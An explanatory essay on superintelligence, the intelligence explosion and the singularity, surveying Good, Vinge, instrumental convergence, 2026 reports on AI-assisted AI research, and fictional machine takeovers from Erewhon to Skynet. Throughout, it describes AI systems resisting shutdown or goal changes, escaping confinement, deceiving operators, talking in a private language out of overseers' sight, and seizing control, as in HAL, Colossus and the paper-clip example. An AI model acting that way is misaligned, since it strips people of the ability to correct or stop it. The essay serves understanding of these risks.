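# The fear of superintelligent AI and the technological singularity in literature and film

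## What do superintelligence, intelligence explosion and singularity mean?

Stories about machines that become more intelligent than people and take control from them date back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and they have been a regular subject of film since the 1960s. Over the same period, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether anything like this could really happen. These researchers share a vocabulary with the storytellers but usually describe a different danger. Audiences tend to remember the film villain, of which Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) is the best known, as a machine that hates humanity. In the researchers' argument, a machine harms people without hating them, because it pursues an ordinary goal that its makers specified badly and is far better than people at achieving its goals. People lose out much as animals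 lose a forest to a road builder who has nothing against them.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which machines design more capable machines, which do the same again, so that ability rises very fast. *Takeoff* is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. People often mean different things by the *technological singularity*.

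### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human engineer could. The new machine would be an even better designer, and after enough rounds human intelligence would be far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

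Most of this follows from the definition, but the argument also rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can build such a machine. Good thought it more likely than not that they would do so in the twentieth century. He expected them to need a better understanding of the brain first, so much of the paper discusses how groups of nerve cells might store memory and meaning. He was wrong about the date, and today's systems owe more to training on huge amounts of text than to any theory of the brain, but neither mistake weakens the argument much. The second, less obvious assumption is that each machine improves on its predecessor by enough to keep the process going. A machine might be able to design a better one but manage only a slight improvement, with great effort. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and sceptics have questioned that step ever since.

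Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He did not intend the paper as a warning. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not explore what would happen if it were not.

### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, discussed the question of control at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) agreed that Good had captured the essence of the runaway, but argued for a consequence that Good had not pursued, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

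That is only an analogy, but Vinge supported it by considering how people might try to stay in charge. They might lock the machine up and look only at its answers, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the prisoner, confined at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over several such years the prisoner would find a way out. People might instead build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to work would also make the machine less able than a rival without them, so competition would favour the dangerous design. He also did not expect governments to stop the research, however frightened they were, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and whoever forbids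 it lets someone else get there first.

The prisoner in the thought experiment wants to escape because a human would. Vinge gave no comparable reason for a machine to want anything, and later writers had to supply one. He still named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and thought there might be worse ones. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

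### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. According to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in a conversation about technical progress, which kept accelerating and seemed to approach a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge observed that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

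People use the word "singularity" in several senses. Some mean the runaway process that Good described, in which machines improve machines. Vinge meant the point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives change and people can no longer foresee events, a limit that also troubled him as a novelist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil means the steep part of a long acceleration in technology, which he considers regular enough to date. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2007 that these senses conflict. Extrapolating a curve past the arrival of superhuman minds requires the foresight that Vinge expected to fail, and a smooth curve is incompatible with Good's sudden upswing.

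The ambiguity has become a practical problem because the heads of AI companies now apply the word to the present. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's sense than to Vinge's. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted the phrase when he gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory. His metaphor leaves the timing largely open.

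### When does self-improvement run away?

A numerical example helps clarify the disagreement over Good's argument. Suppose that the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and that each later machine needs half as long as the one before. The designs take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. The total never passes 24 months, no matter how many designs are added. After ten designs, about 17 hours remain before the two-year mark, and infinitely many further generations fit into that time.

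If each design instead takes 10% longer than the last (12 months, 13.2, 14.5 and so on), ten designs take almost 16 years and twenty take 57. The machines keep improving, but there is no date by which all the generations would be finished. In general, if each design takes *r* times as long as the one before, all the generations together take 12 / (1 − *r*) months when *r* is below 1, and the total grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more.

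The value of *r* depends on two opposing effects. Each new machine does research faster than the last, which shortens the time needed to design the next one, but designers find the easy improvements first, which lengthens it. If every machine works four times as fast as its predecessor while the next improvement is twice as hard, *r* is 2/4, the halving case. If every machine works twice as fast and the next improvement is 2.2 times as hard, *r* is 1.1. A believer in the intelligence explosion and a sceptic can therefore agree on how machines improve machines and still expect very different futures, because they disagree about whether research speed grows faster than difficulty. Nobody has measured the growth of either over a long series of generations.

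The infinite case is an idealisation. A real runaway would stop accelerating at some point, because any design takes some minimum time, factories need months to make chips, and physics limits how fast a computer can run. Safety depends on how far ability climbs before then. The slower case is not entirely reassuring either, because if each generation is twice as capable as the last, ten generations bring a thousandfold gain, and 16 years is not long for laws and institutions to adjust.

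### Why a machine without hatred could be dangerous

The argument that such machines would be dangerous depends on two ideas besides speed. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning for instrumental convergence in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it under that name in 2012.

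Bostrom's best-known example is a machine with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine is misaligned because its owner wanted a profitable factory, not unlimited paper clips. Even if nobody has told it to protect itself, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it would then make no more clips. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, since it would make fewer clips with a different one, and to acquire money, electricity, metal and computing power, which would help it make more. A machine built to cure a disease would have nearly the same intermediate aims, hence the term "convergence". An engineer could fix these tendencies in a machine of modest ability. But an engineer could not outwit a superintelligence, so the same tendencies could end with people losing control of the resources they live on.

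An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The second category includes outcomes in which people survive but have no say, as might happen after an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems hold decisive power instead of people.

Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution, and that intelligence can exist without it. This is true, but the paper-clip machine seeks power only because power is useful for making paper clips. A more serious objection is that the reasoning applies most clearly to a machine that pursues one open-ended goal with complete consistency, and a system that learned from human writing and human feedback may have no such goal. Instrumental convergence cannot settle whether training produces anything like one, so that question needs experiments.

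### Objections to the intelligence explosion

Machine-learning researchers have long disagreed about the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a survey published in 2017, 29% of respondents thought it likely or quite likely that the argument for one was broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates today's language models, but the objections behind the answers are still current.

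A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that technologies follow an S-shaped curve, in which improvement speeds up and then levels off. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, have noted this pattern. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer and brain theorist, has argued that self-improving machines would only reach the limits on computer size and speed sooner. In 1993, Vinge considered a similar possibility, in which hardware progress levels off because people never manage to automate the design work. This would leave very powerful computers but no runaway self-improvement. The usual reply is that progress may level off, but nothing known about S-shaped curves implies that it would do so at human ability. Reaching a much higher plateau sooner would also leave less time to learn how to control the machines.

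Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did 80% of the work of research instantly, the remaining 20% would still limit the total speedup to a factor of five. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark with data from inside the company, gives a small example. As AI wrote more of the code, human review became the new constraint. But some bottlenecks can be eased. Anthropic now has its Claude models review every proposed code change, and it estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Computing power, electricity and chip factories will be harder to speed up than code review.

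The objection closest to current practice is that machines lack judgement about which problems are worth working on. Favaro and Clark took this seriously, but answered that progress in AI comes mostly from patient work (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it), which machines already do well. They also offered evidence that machines' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive turn, and asked various models for a next step without showing them what followed. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. But these moments were chosen because the human had gone wrong. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model did the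 judging in both tests.

### AI research by AI at the end of 2026

Engineers now call Good's loop *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. In its full form, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where experts disagreed about the significance of AI companies' growing use of AI. Some saw it as a step towards fully automated research, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

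Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. In a standing test, each new model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude agents also studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open research question. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Favaro and Clark wrote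 of complete self-improvement, "We are not there yet."

None of this shows directly whether progress as a whole has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. It attributed this to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering, so AI systems doing research need not be the cause. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found a sharp rise in the rate at which software vulnerabilities are discovered and some rise in the rate of mathematical discovery, though its August count for mathematics is now out of date. It found no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms, the area that matters most for self-improvement. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, for example, AI was credited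 with five contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. METR added that laboratories may be keeping their best findings to themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some components of it. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, AI wrote over 75% of DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to edit about 88% of changes. An internal index built on 92 tests had risen about 30% faster per month since April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. DeepMind also drew on a survey of just 12 senior staff, which makes its finding less firm.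 In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, similarly placed the industry "pretty far from the end state of RSI" while describing agents that already help researchers build models.

At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, sounded more confident. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, reported in Barkha Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), he credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models. He gave no measure of the effect. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he did not describe the method and that he traced much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier. His remarks may be compatible with the October report, since AI can contribute to each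 new model without yet changing the overall trend, and he was speaking after further releases. But the report is the better guide to how far recursive self-improvement had gone by the autumn, because it contains measurements.

In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark also warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. Kavukcuoglu told his interviewer that Google would keep human oversight of the process for the same reason.

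## How did fiction imagine machines taking over before the singularity had a name?

When Good published his argument in 1965, novelists and playwrights had been imagining the end of human control for about a century, though few had imagined anything like an intelligence explosion. In their stories, machines displace people by evolving faster, rebelling, making them dependent, or taking such good care of them that they have nothing left to decide. These plots call for different precautions. Confining a machine might stop a rebellion, but it would not help people who cannot live without that machine.

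### Succession by evolution

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and applied it to the steam engine. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he treated the lever as the common ancestor of all machinery and marvelled at how far machines had advanced from it to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. Animals and plants had changed far more slowly. Machines could evolve without offspring because people keep the designs that serve them and scrap the others. This selection by humans works faster than natural selection does among animals.

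Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected these machines to depend on humans for fuel, repairs and new machines, and to look after humans as kindly as people look after horses and dogs. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, human servitude had already begun.

In *Erewhon*, nine years later, he imagined a country that had followed this advice. The narrator learns that some 500 years earlier, a treatise called *The Book of the Machines* set off a civil war said to have killed half the population. The enemies of machinery won, partly because their professors insisted on using every improvement in weapons during the war. They then abolished all the inventions of the previous 271 years, a limit they chose after years of arguing over a mangle that washerwomen used.

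The treatise makes a better case than the letter because it answers objections. Machines need human help to reproduce, but red clover needs the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. An engine has no will of its own, but its driver stops only where others have told him to, and he obeys because he needs food and warmth. The most important objection is that machines exist only to serve, and that people abandon any machine that fails to. The author replies that machines gain power by serving. Anyone who neglects machinery falls behind competitors who improve it, so everyone has to keep improving it, and the more people rely on machines, the less they can do without them. He claims that if all machines and all knowledge of mechanics disappeared at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. Butler writes in *Erewhon* that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches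 into the master". The author expects no battle, because most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price.

Butler's argument is close to Vinge's 1993 argument that competition favours the dangerous design. But Butler's characters talk of a much slower change, over ten thousand or a hundred thousand years, because people still do all the designing.

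Butler's own opinion is unclear. In a preface of 1872 he denied that he had meant to mock Darwin, and hinted that the chapters imitated the misuse of analogy in some other book. He told Darwin in a letter that he had first developed the idea for fun. *Erewhon* also contains a reply to the treatise, which Butler based on his second newspaper article. The reply's author regards machines as extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of the memory, and a limb cannot be its owner's rival. The analogy with evolution is weak here, because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive, whereas people select machines for their usefulness, a process that gives machines no interests of their own. This objection does not defeat the competition argument, which does not require machines to want anything.

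Other Victorians had similar thoughts. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about evolving machines, identifies at least three authors in the twenty years after 1860 who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and about what such machines might mean for humanity.

*The Last Evolution*, a magazine story by John W. Campbell (1932), marks the step from Butler to Good, because its machines take over the designing. In the story, machines do all the productive work, and the human population has fallen from almost ten billion to two million. Aliens attack with a ray that kills living tissue but leaves machines unharmed. In a single day the machines build F-1, a new kind of mind containing six centuries of scientific knowledge. F-1 builds a better machine, F-2, but burns out its own generators doing so. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing and dissolves it. Within hours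 there are thousands of small intelligent warships, and soon afterwards F-2 creates a being of pure energy powerful enough to send the aliens home without a fight.

One of these steps goes wrong when the first energy being tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and fires on it. F-2 dodges and destroys the being with a power station it had built beforehand. F-2's second attempt is friendly, though Campbell doesn't explain what F-2 changed. F-2 can correct its mistake only because it still controls something stronger than its creation, an advantage human designers would lose once a machine had surpassed them.

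Campbell avoided the harder question of what the machines would eventually have done with people. The machines fight loyally for humanity, but the aliens wipe it out. One of the last two men takes comfort in this because he considers humanity a parasite that would have held the machines back.

### Revolt

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. A factory makes his robots from artificial living matter, not metal, and spins their nerves in a mill. Their designer left out everything that does not help with work, so a robot remembers all it hears and wants nothing. Each one costs 150 dollars and replaces two and a half workers.

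The uprising builds over years, mostly through people's own actions. When workers in America smash the robots that have taken their jobs, other people give the robots guns to use against them. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. Human births stop. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want bigger armies. Meanwhile Helena, the wife of the factory's manager, persuades its chief physiologist, Dr Gall, to make some robots more like people, hoping they will not hate humans. The change has the opposite effect, and one altered robot, Radius, says he wants to be master over people. The robots seize the world's weapons, telegraphs, railways and ships, and issue a manifesto ordering one another to kill all human beings and then go back to work.

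In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the besieged managers argue about who is to blame for the robots' revolt. Gall blames himself, because he made the robots irritable. The business manager replies that Gall altered only about one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, which demand determined and nobody at the factory really chose. Alquist, the builder, blames the pursuit of profit. A more careful laboratory would have prevented the disaster if Gall is right, but only delayed it a little if the business manager is. The synopsis printed with the English text supports Gall's explanation, on the grounds that a few hundred altered robots were enough to lead the rest.

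On either account, Čapek's robots are harmless until they acquire pride, fear and resentment, none of which Bostrom's paper-clip machine needs. The play comes closer to the researchers' argument in one detail. Gall makes robots feel pain only to keep them from putting their hands in the machinery, and Radius later trembles when Gall threatens him with the stamping mill.

The robots also make a mistake that a superintelligence presumably would not. They kill everyone except Alquist before they know how to make more robots, and Helena has burned the only instructions. Eight million robots die in the first year, and the rest expect to be gone within twenty. The play ends with two robots who have fallen in love. In the version English readers had in the 1920s, the translator had merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University's guide to the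 play. Many critics have read the play as being about labour, and Seton Hill University quotes Čapek as saying that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

### Dependence

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in identical underground rooms, where the Machine supplies their air, food and music and lets them lecture to one another at a distance. The Machine neither rebels nor improves. Many people tend it, but each knows only a small part, and nobody alive understands the whole.

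The Machine breaks down so gradually that people get used to it. Vashti, the main character, notices a fault in the music she teaches and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which says it will forward the complaint in its turn. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) recounts how people come to accept the bad music, smelly bathwater and defective poetry. Then the beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. In the final chapter, which HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015) reprints, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Most people pray to their copies of the instruction manual. One day the communication system fails everywhere at once, and the underground civilisation dies.

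Forster's Machine does what its builders wanted until it wears out, so perfect alignment would not have saved anyone. The danger comes from the skills people have lost, and no single fault is bad enough to make them relearn those skills. A more capable machine could repair itself and spare its users from breakdowns, but they would be no better able to object to anything it did.

### Benevolent control

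The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" never break down. Campbell, by then the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, published the story in July 1947. Underhill, a struggling dealer in household robots, finds that a rival has opened a shop selling sleek black humanoids. Their purpose is "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm" (Williamson, 1947).

The humanoids do the cooking, because knives and stoves are dangerous, and the driving, because people have accidents. They take away tools and discourage sport. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of the novel that followed, they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. They also treat unhappiness as harm, so they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the surgery removes both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled.

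Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He built them after a war in which his discoveries had served as weapons, and because he no longer trusted people, he designed the control centre so that nobody could tamper with it. He now regrets this and tries to destroy the control centre from a distance. He fails, the humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill assures them that he is perfectly happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

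No part of the directive is malicious, and the humanoids follow it exactly. But "obey" and "guard" conflict whenever someone wants to take a risk, and the humanoids put guarding first. Sledge's precaution against misuse also prevents him from correcting his own mistake. This is misalignment as AI researchers use the term, and it arises even though the humanoids have no wish for power.

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard treats Williamson's story as an example of how science fiction writers answer one another. Five years before the story, Isaac Asimov had given his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Troynovant observes that Williamson's directive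 makes nearly the same points. His humanoids show what the words "through inaction" could lead to if a robot applied them to everyday risks such as smoking or using the stairs.

Asimov explored the same possibility in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), but with more sympathy for the machines. Four great computers, called the Machines, manage the world economy, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear. A steel company overproduces by 20,000 tons, and a Mexican canal falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-machine society are ignoring the computers' instructions to discredit them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin agrees, but explains that the Machines have allowed for this disobedience and are deliberately causing the errors so that their opponents lose influential jobs.

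Calvin reasons that the Machines have extended the first law from individual people to humanity. Humanity now depends on them, so whatever threatens them threatens humanity, and their first duty is to preserve themselves. The story describes instrumental convergence almost six decades before Omohundro's paper. The Machines also refuse to explain themselves, because the truth might hurt people's feelings. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always determined its future. Her argument depends on the Machines being right about what is good for people, which no one can check by the end of the story.

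### What early researchers took from fiction

Some of the founders of computing drew on these stories. In his 1951 Manchester lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Unlike Butler's machines, Turing's would not need people to breed them for thousands of years, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

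The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, preferred to illustrate the danger with tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple use a charm to wish for 200 pounds. The next day, they learn that their son has been killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and they are offered 200 pounds in compensation. Wiener compared the charm to a computer, which carries out an instruction without the conditions a human listener would take for granted, such as the couple's unstated wish that their son stay alive.

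Wiener took an example of a different failure from Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it does what he wants, but he doesn't know the word that stops it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water. In *Science* in 1960, Wiener warned that a machine may act so much faster than people think that they notice a mistake too late to intervene. If they cannot interfere, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

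Wiener's example was a military computer that learned strategy by playing war games. It would learn to win by whatever rules its programmers used to keep score. If those rules did not count the survival of its own country, the computer might sacrifice the country to win on points. Stuart Russell and other AI researchers still quote the 1960 article as an early statement of the alignment problem. Wiener argued by analogy and gave no evidence that real programs behave this way, although he could point to Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel.

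### HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), became famous for refusing to obey. Kubrick wrote the film with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter. It talks, plays chess and claims that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation.

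HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission, and a moment later reports that part of the antenna linking the ship with Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman fetches the part, and he and Poole find nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made an error, but HAL blames human error. The two men shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if the part works. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses a pod to kill him. While Bowman is out recovering the body, HAL switches off the life support of the sleeping crew. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, explaining, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

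Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock without a helmet and removes HAL's memory modules one by one. A recorded message then reveals that the purpose of the voyage is to investigate a signal from an alien object. Until then, HAL was the only one awake on board who knew this.

The film gives no further explanation, so a viewer could conclude that HAL made a mistake and killed to cover it up. Clarke gave a fuller account in his novel of the same title, which he wrote alongside the film. HAL's makers had built it to report information accurately, but mission planners then ordered it to hide the truth from the two men it worked with. The conflict disturbed its judgement, and it began to make errors and to resent the link with Earth, through which others monitored its performance. Clarke wrote that HAL might still have coped if the astronauts had not threatened to disconnect it. HAL had never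 slept, so it did not know that one can wake up again. It decided to remove the crew "without rancor" and continue the mission alone, as its orders for an extreme emergency allowed. In the sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer gives the same diagnosis and blames the officials who ordered the deception.

Clarke's account fits the film, but the recorded message is the only strong evidence for it on screen. If HAL malfunctioned, the remedy is a more reliable computer, but if its orders conflicted, even a perfectly reliable computer might have done the same. HAL's line about the mission fits either explanation and is a clear example of instrumental convergence. HAL is still far from a superintelligence. It designs no successor, and it loses to one man because it did not consider that he might cross a few metres of vacuum without a helmet.

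Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both advised Kubrick, but the film seems to owe less to their theories than people sometimes assume. In an interview for the book *HAL's Legacy* (1997), Minsky recalled that Kubrick asked him what computers might look like in 2001 and whether they would be able to speak, but would not discuss the plot. When Minsky saw a set full of colourful labels, he said a real machine would probably consist of plain black boxes, and Kubrick had the set redesigned. Good's contribution is harder to trace. Biographical notes describe him as a consultant on supercomputers, but the film contains no intelligence explosion. The clearest sign of either man's influence is a passage in Clarke's novel that credits "Minsky and Good" with showing in the 1980s how neural networks could grow automatically through learning. The passage offers a guess about how engineers might build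 HAL, but does not help explain why it kills.

### Colossus

D. F. Jones, a former British naval officer, published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent's film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, followed in 1970. Both begin with the United States giving control of its nuclear missiles to a computer that cannot panic, get angry or misread a warning, a decision that seems reasonable at the time. In the film, the computer's designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and surrounds it with lethal radiation so that no enemy can sabotage it. The President announces that the world is safer.

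Colossus soon reports that another system exists. The Soviet Union has secretly built a counterpart, Guardian, and Colossus demands a link with it. Forbin's team agrees out of curiosity. The computers start with multiplication tables, progress within hours to mathematics unknown to humans, then settle on a common language that nobody else can read. Alarmed, both governments cut the connection. Colossus tells them to restore it, and when they hesitate, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments give in. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other hits a Soviet oil complex, and the governments invent cover stories for the public.

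From then on, people try to regain control by deception. Forbin persuades Colossus that he needs private nights with a colleague, who passes messages to the others. An attempt to overload the computer fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible shot. Technicians then start replacing the missiles' triggers with dummies under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus lets them work for a while, then detonates two warheads in their silos as punishment. In a broadcast to the world, it offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It promises to abolish war, famine and disease, and predicts that Forbin will come to love it, which he says will never happen.

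Colossus never abandons its original purpose of preventing war, but it fulfills that purpose in much the way that Wiener's monkey's paw delivers 200 pounds. Its makers gave it everything it needed to take over, so it does not have to escape or win anyone's trust. Because a deterrent works only if the enemy cannot disable it, they made sure that nobody could, including themselves. In *WarGames* (1983), the military gives a computer similar authority.

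Colossus also improves itself modestly. It becomes more capable by linking with Guardian, and in the film it orders the evacuation of Crete so that workers can build a larger machine there to its design. Its methods are cruder than a superintelligence might choose, since it rules by open threats and needs people to carry out its orders. If it keeps its promises, most people will live longer and more comfortably but have no say in how they live, and losing that say permanently would be an existential catastrophe.

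### AM

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, Russia and China each build an underground computer to run a war too complicated for people to manage. One of them becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and calls itself AM. It then kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years.

AM's motive is hatred, which it declares in a long speech. Its makers gave it a mind but nothing to do with it except wage war. It cannot move about, belong anywhere or create anything, and it takes revenge on the last members of the species that made it. When the narrator, Ted, and the only woman among the prisoners realise that death is the only way out, they kill the others, and Ted then kills her. AM stops him before he can kill himself and turns him into a soft, shapeless creature that cannot harm itself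 or speak.

HAL and Colossus kill people who get in the way of a task, and a different task or better orders might have made them harmless. New orders would not placate AM, because it is angry about having been made at all. Its hatred is also the only thing keeping the five prisoners alive, since a machine indifferent to people would have had no reason to spare them.

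## Is Skynet in The Terminator what AI researchers fear?

Skynet, the military computer in James Cameron's films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), broadly resembles Ellison's AM, but no character in either film claims that Skynet hates anyone. The motive the characters describe is close to what AI researchers worry about, though the war that follows is much further from those concerns.

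### Skynet in the dialogue

Skynet never appears in the first two films. Most of the screen time goes to the killers it sends back from 2029, and audiences learn about Skynet itself from a few lines of dialogue. The political journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes those lines at length in the 2022 Slow Boring essay *The case for Terminator analogies*.

In the first film Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains the future to Sarah Connor, whose unborn son will lead the human resistance. The military had built new defence computers, connected them to everything and trusted them to run it all. The system, Skynet, became intelligent and "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". It decided in a microsecond to exterminate them and started a nuclear war. Machines rounded up the survivors and put them in camps, where they kept some people alive to load bodies. Sarah's son taught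 the prisoners to fight, and by 2029 they had won. As a last resort, Skynet sent a Terminator, a robot covered in living tissue, back in time to kill Sarah before she could have her son.

The second film adds dates and explains what provokes the attack. A reprogrammed Terminator tells Sarah that a company called Cyberdyne will supply computers that fly stealth bombers without crews and with a perfect record. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

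Skynet decides on its own to destroy humanity in Reese's account, but in the Terminator's, people try to destroy it first and it is right to consider them a threat.

The second film also introduces Miles Dyson, an engineer who bears some of the responsibility. He is developing a new processor at Cyberdyne by studying the first Terminator's damaged chip, which is far more advanced than anything the company could have designed. When he learns what his work will lead to, he asks, "How were we supposed to know?" Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, recommends this scene to today's Hollywood. Dyson then helps Sarah destroy his research and dies doing so.

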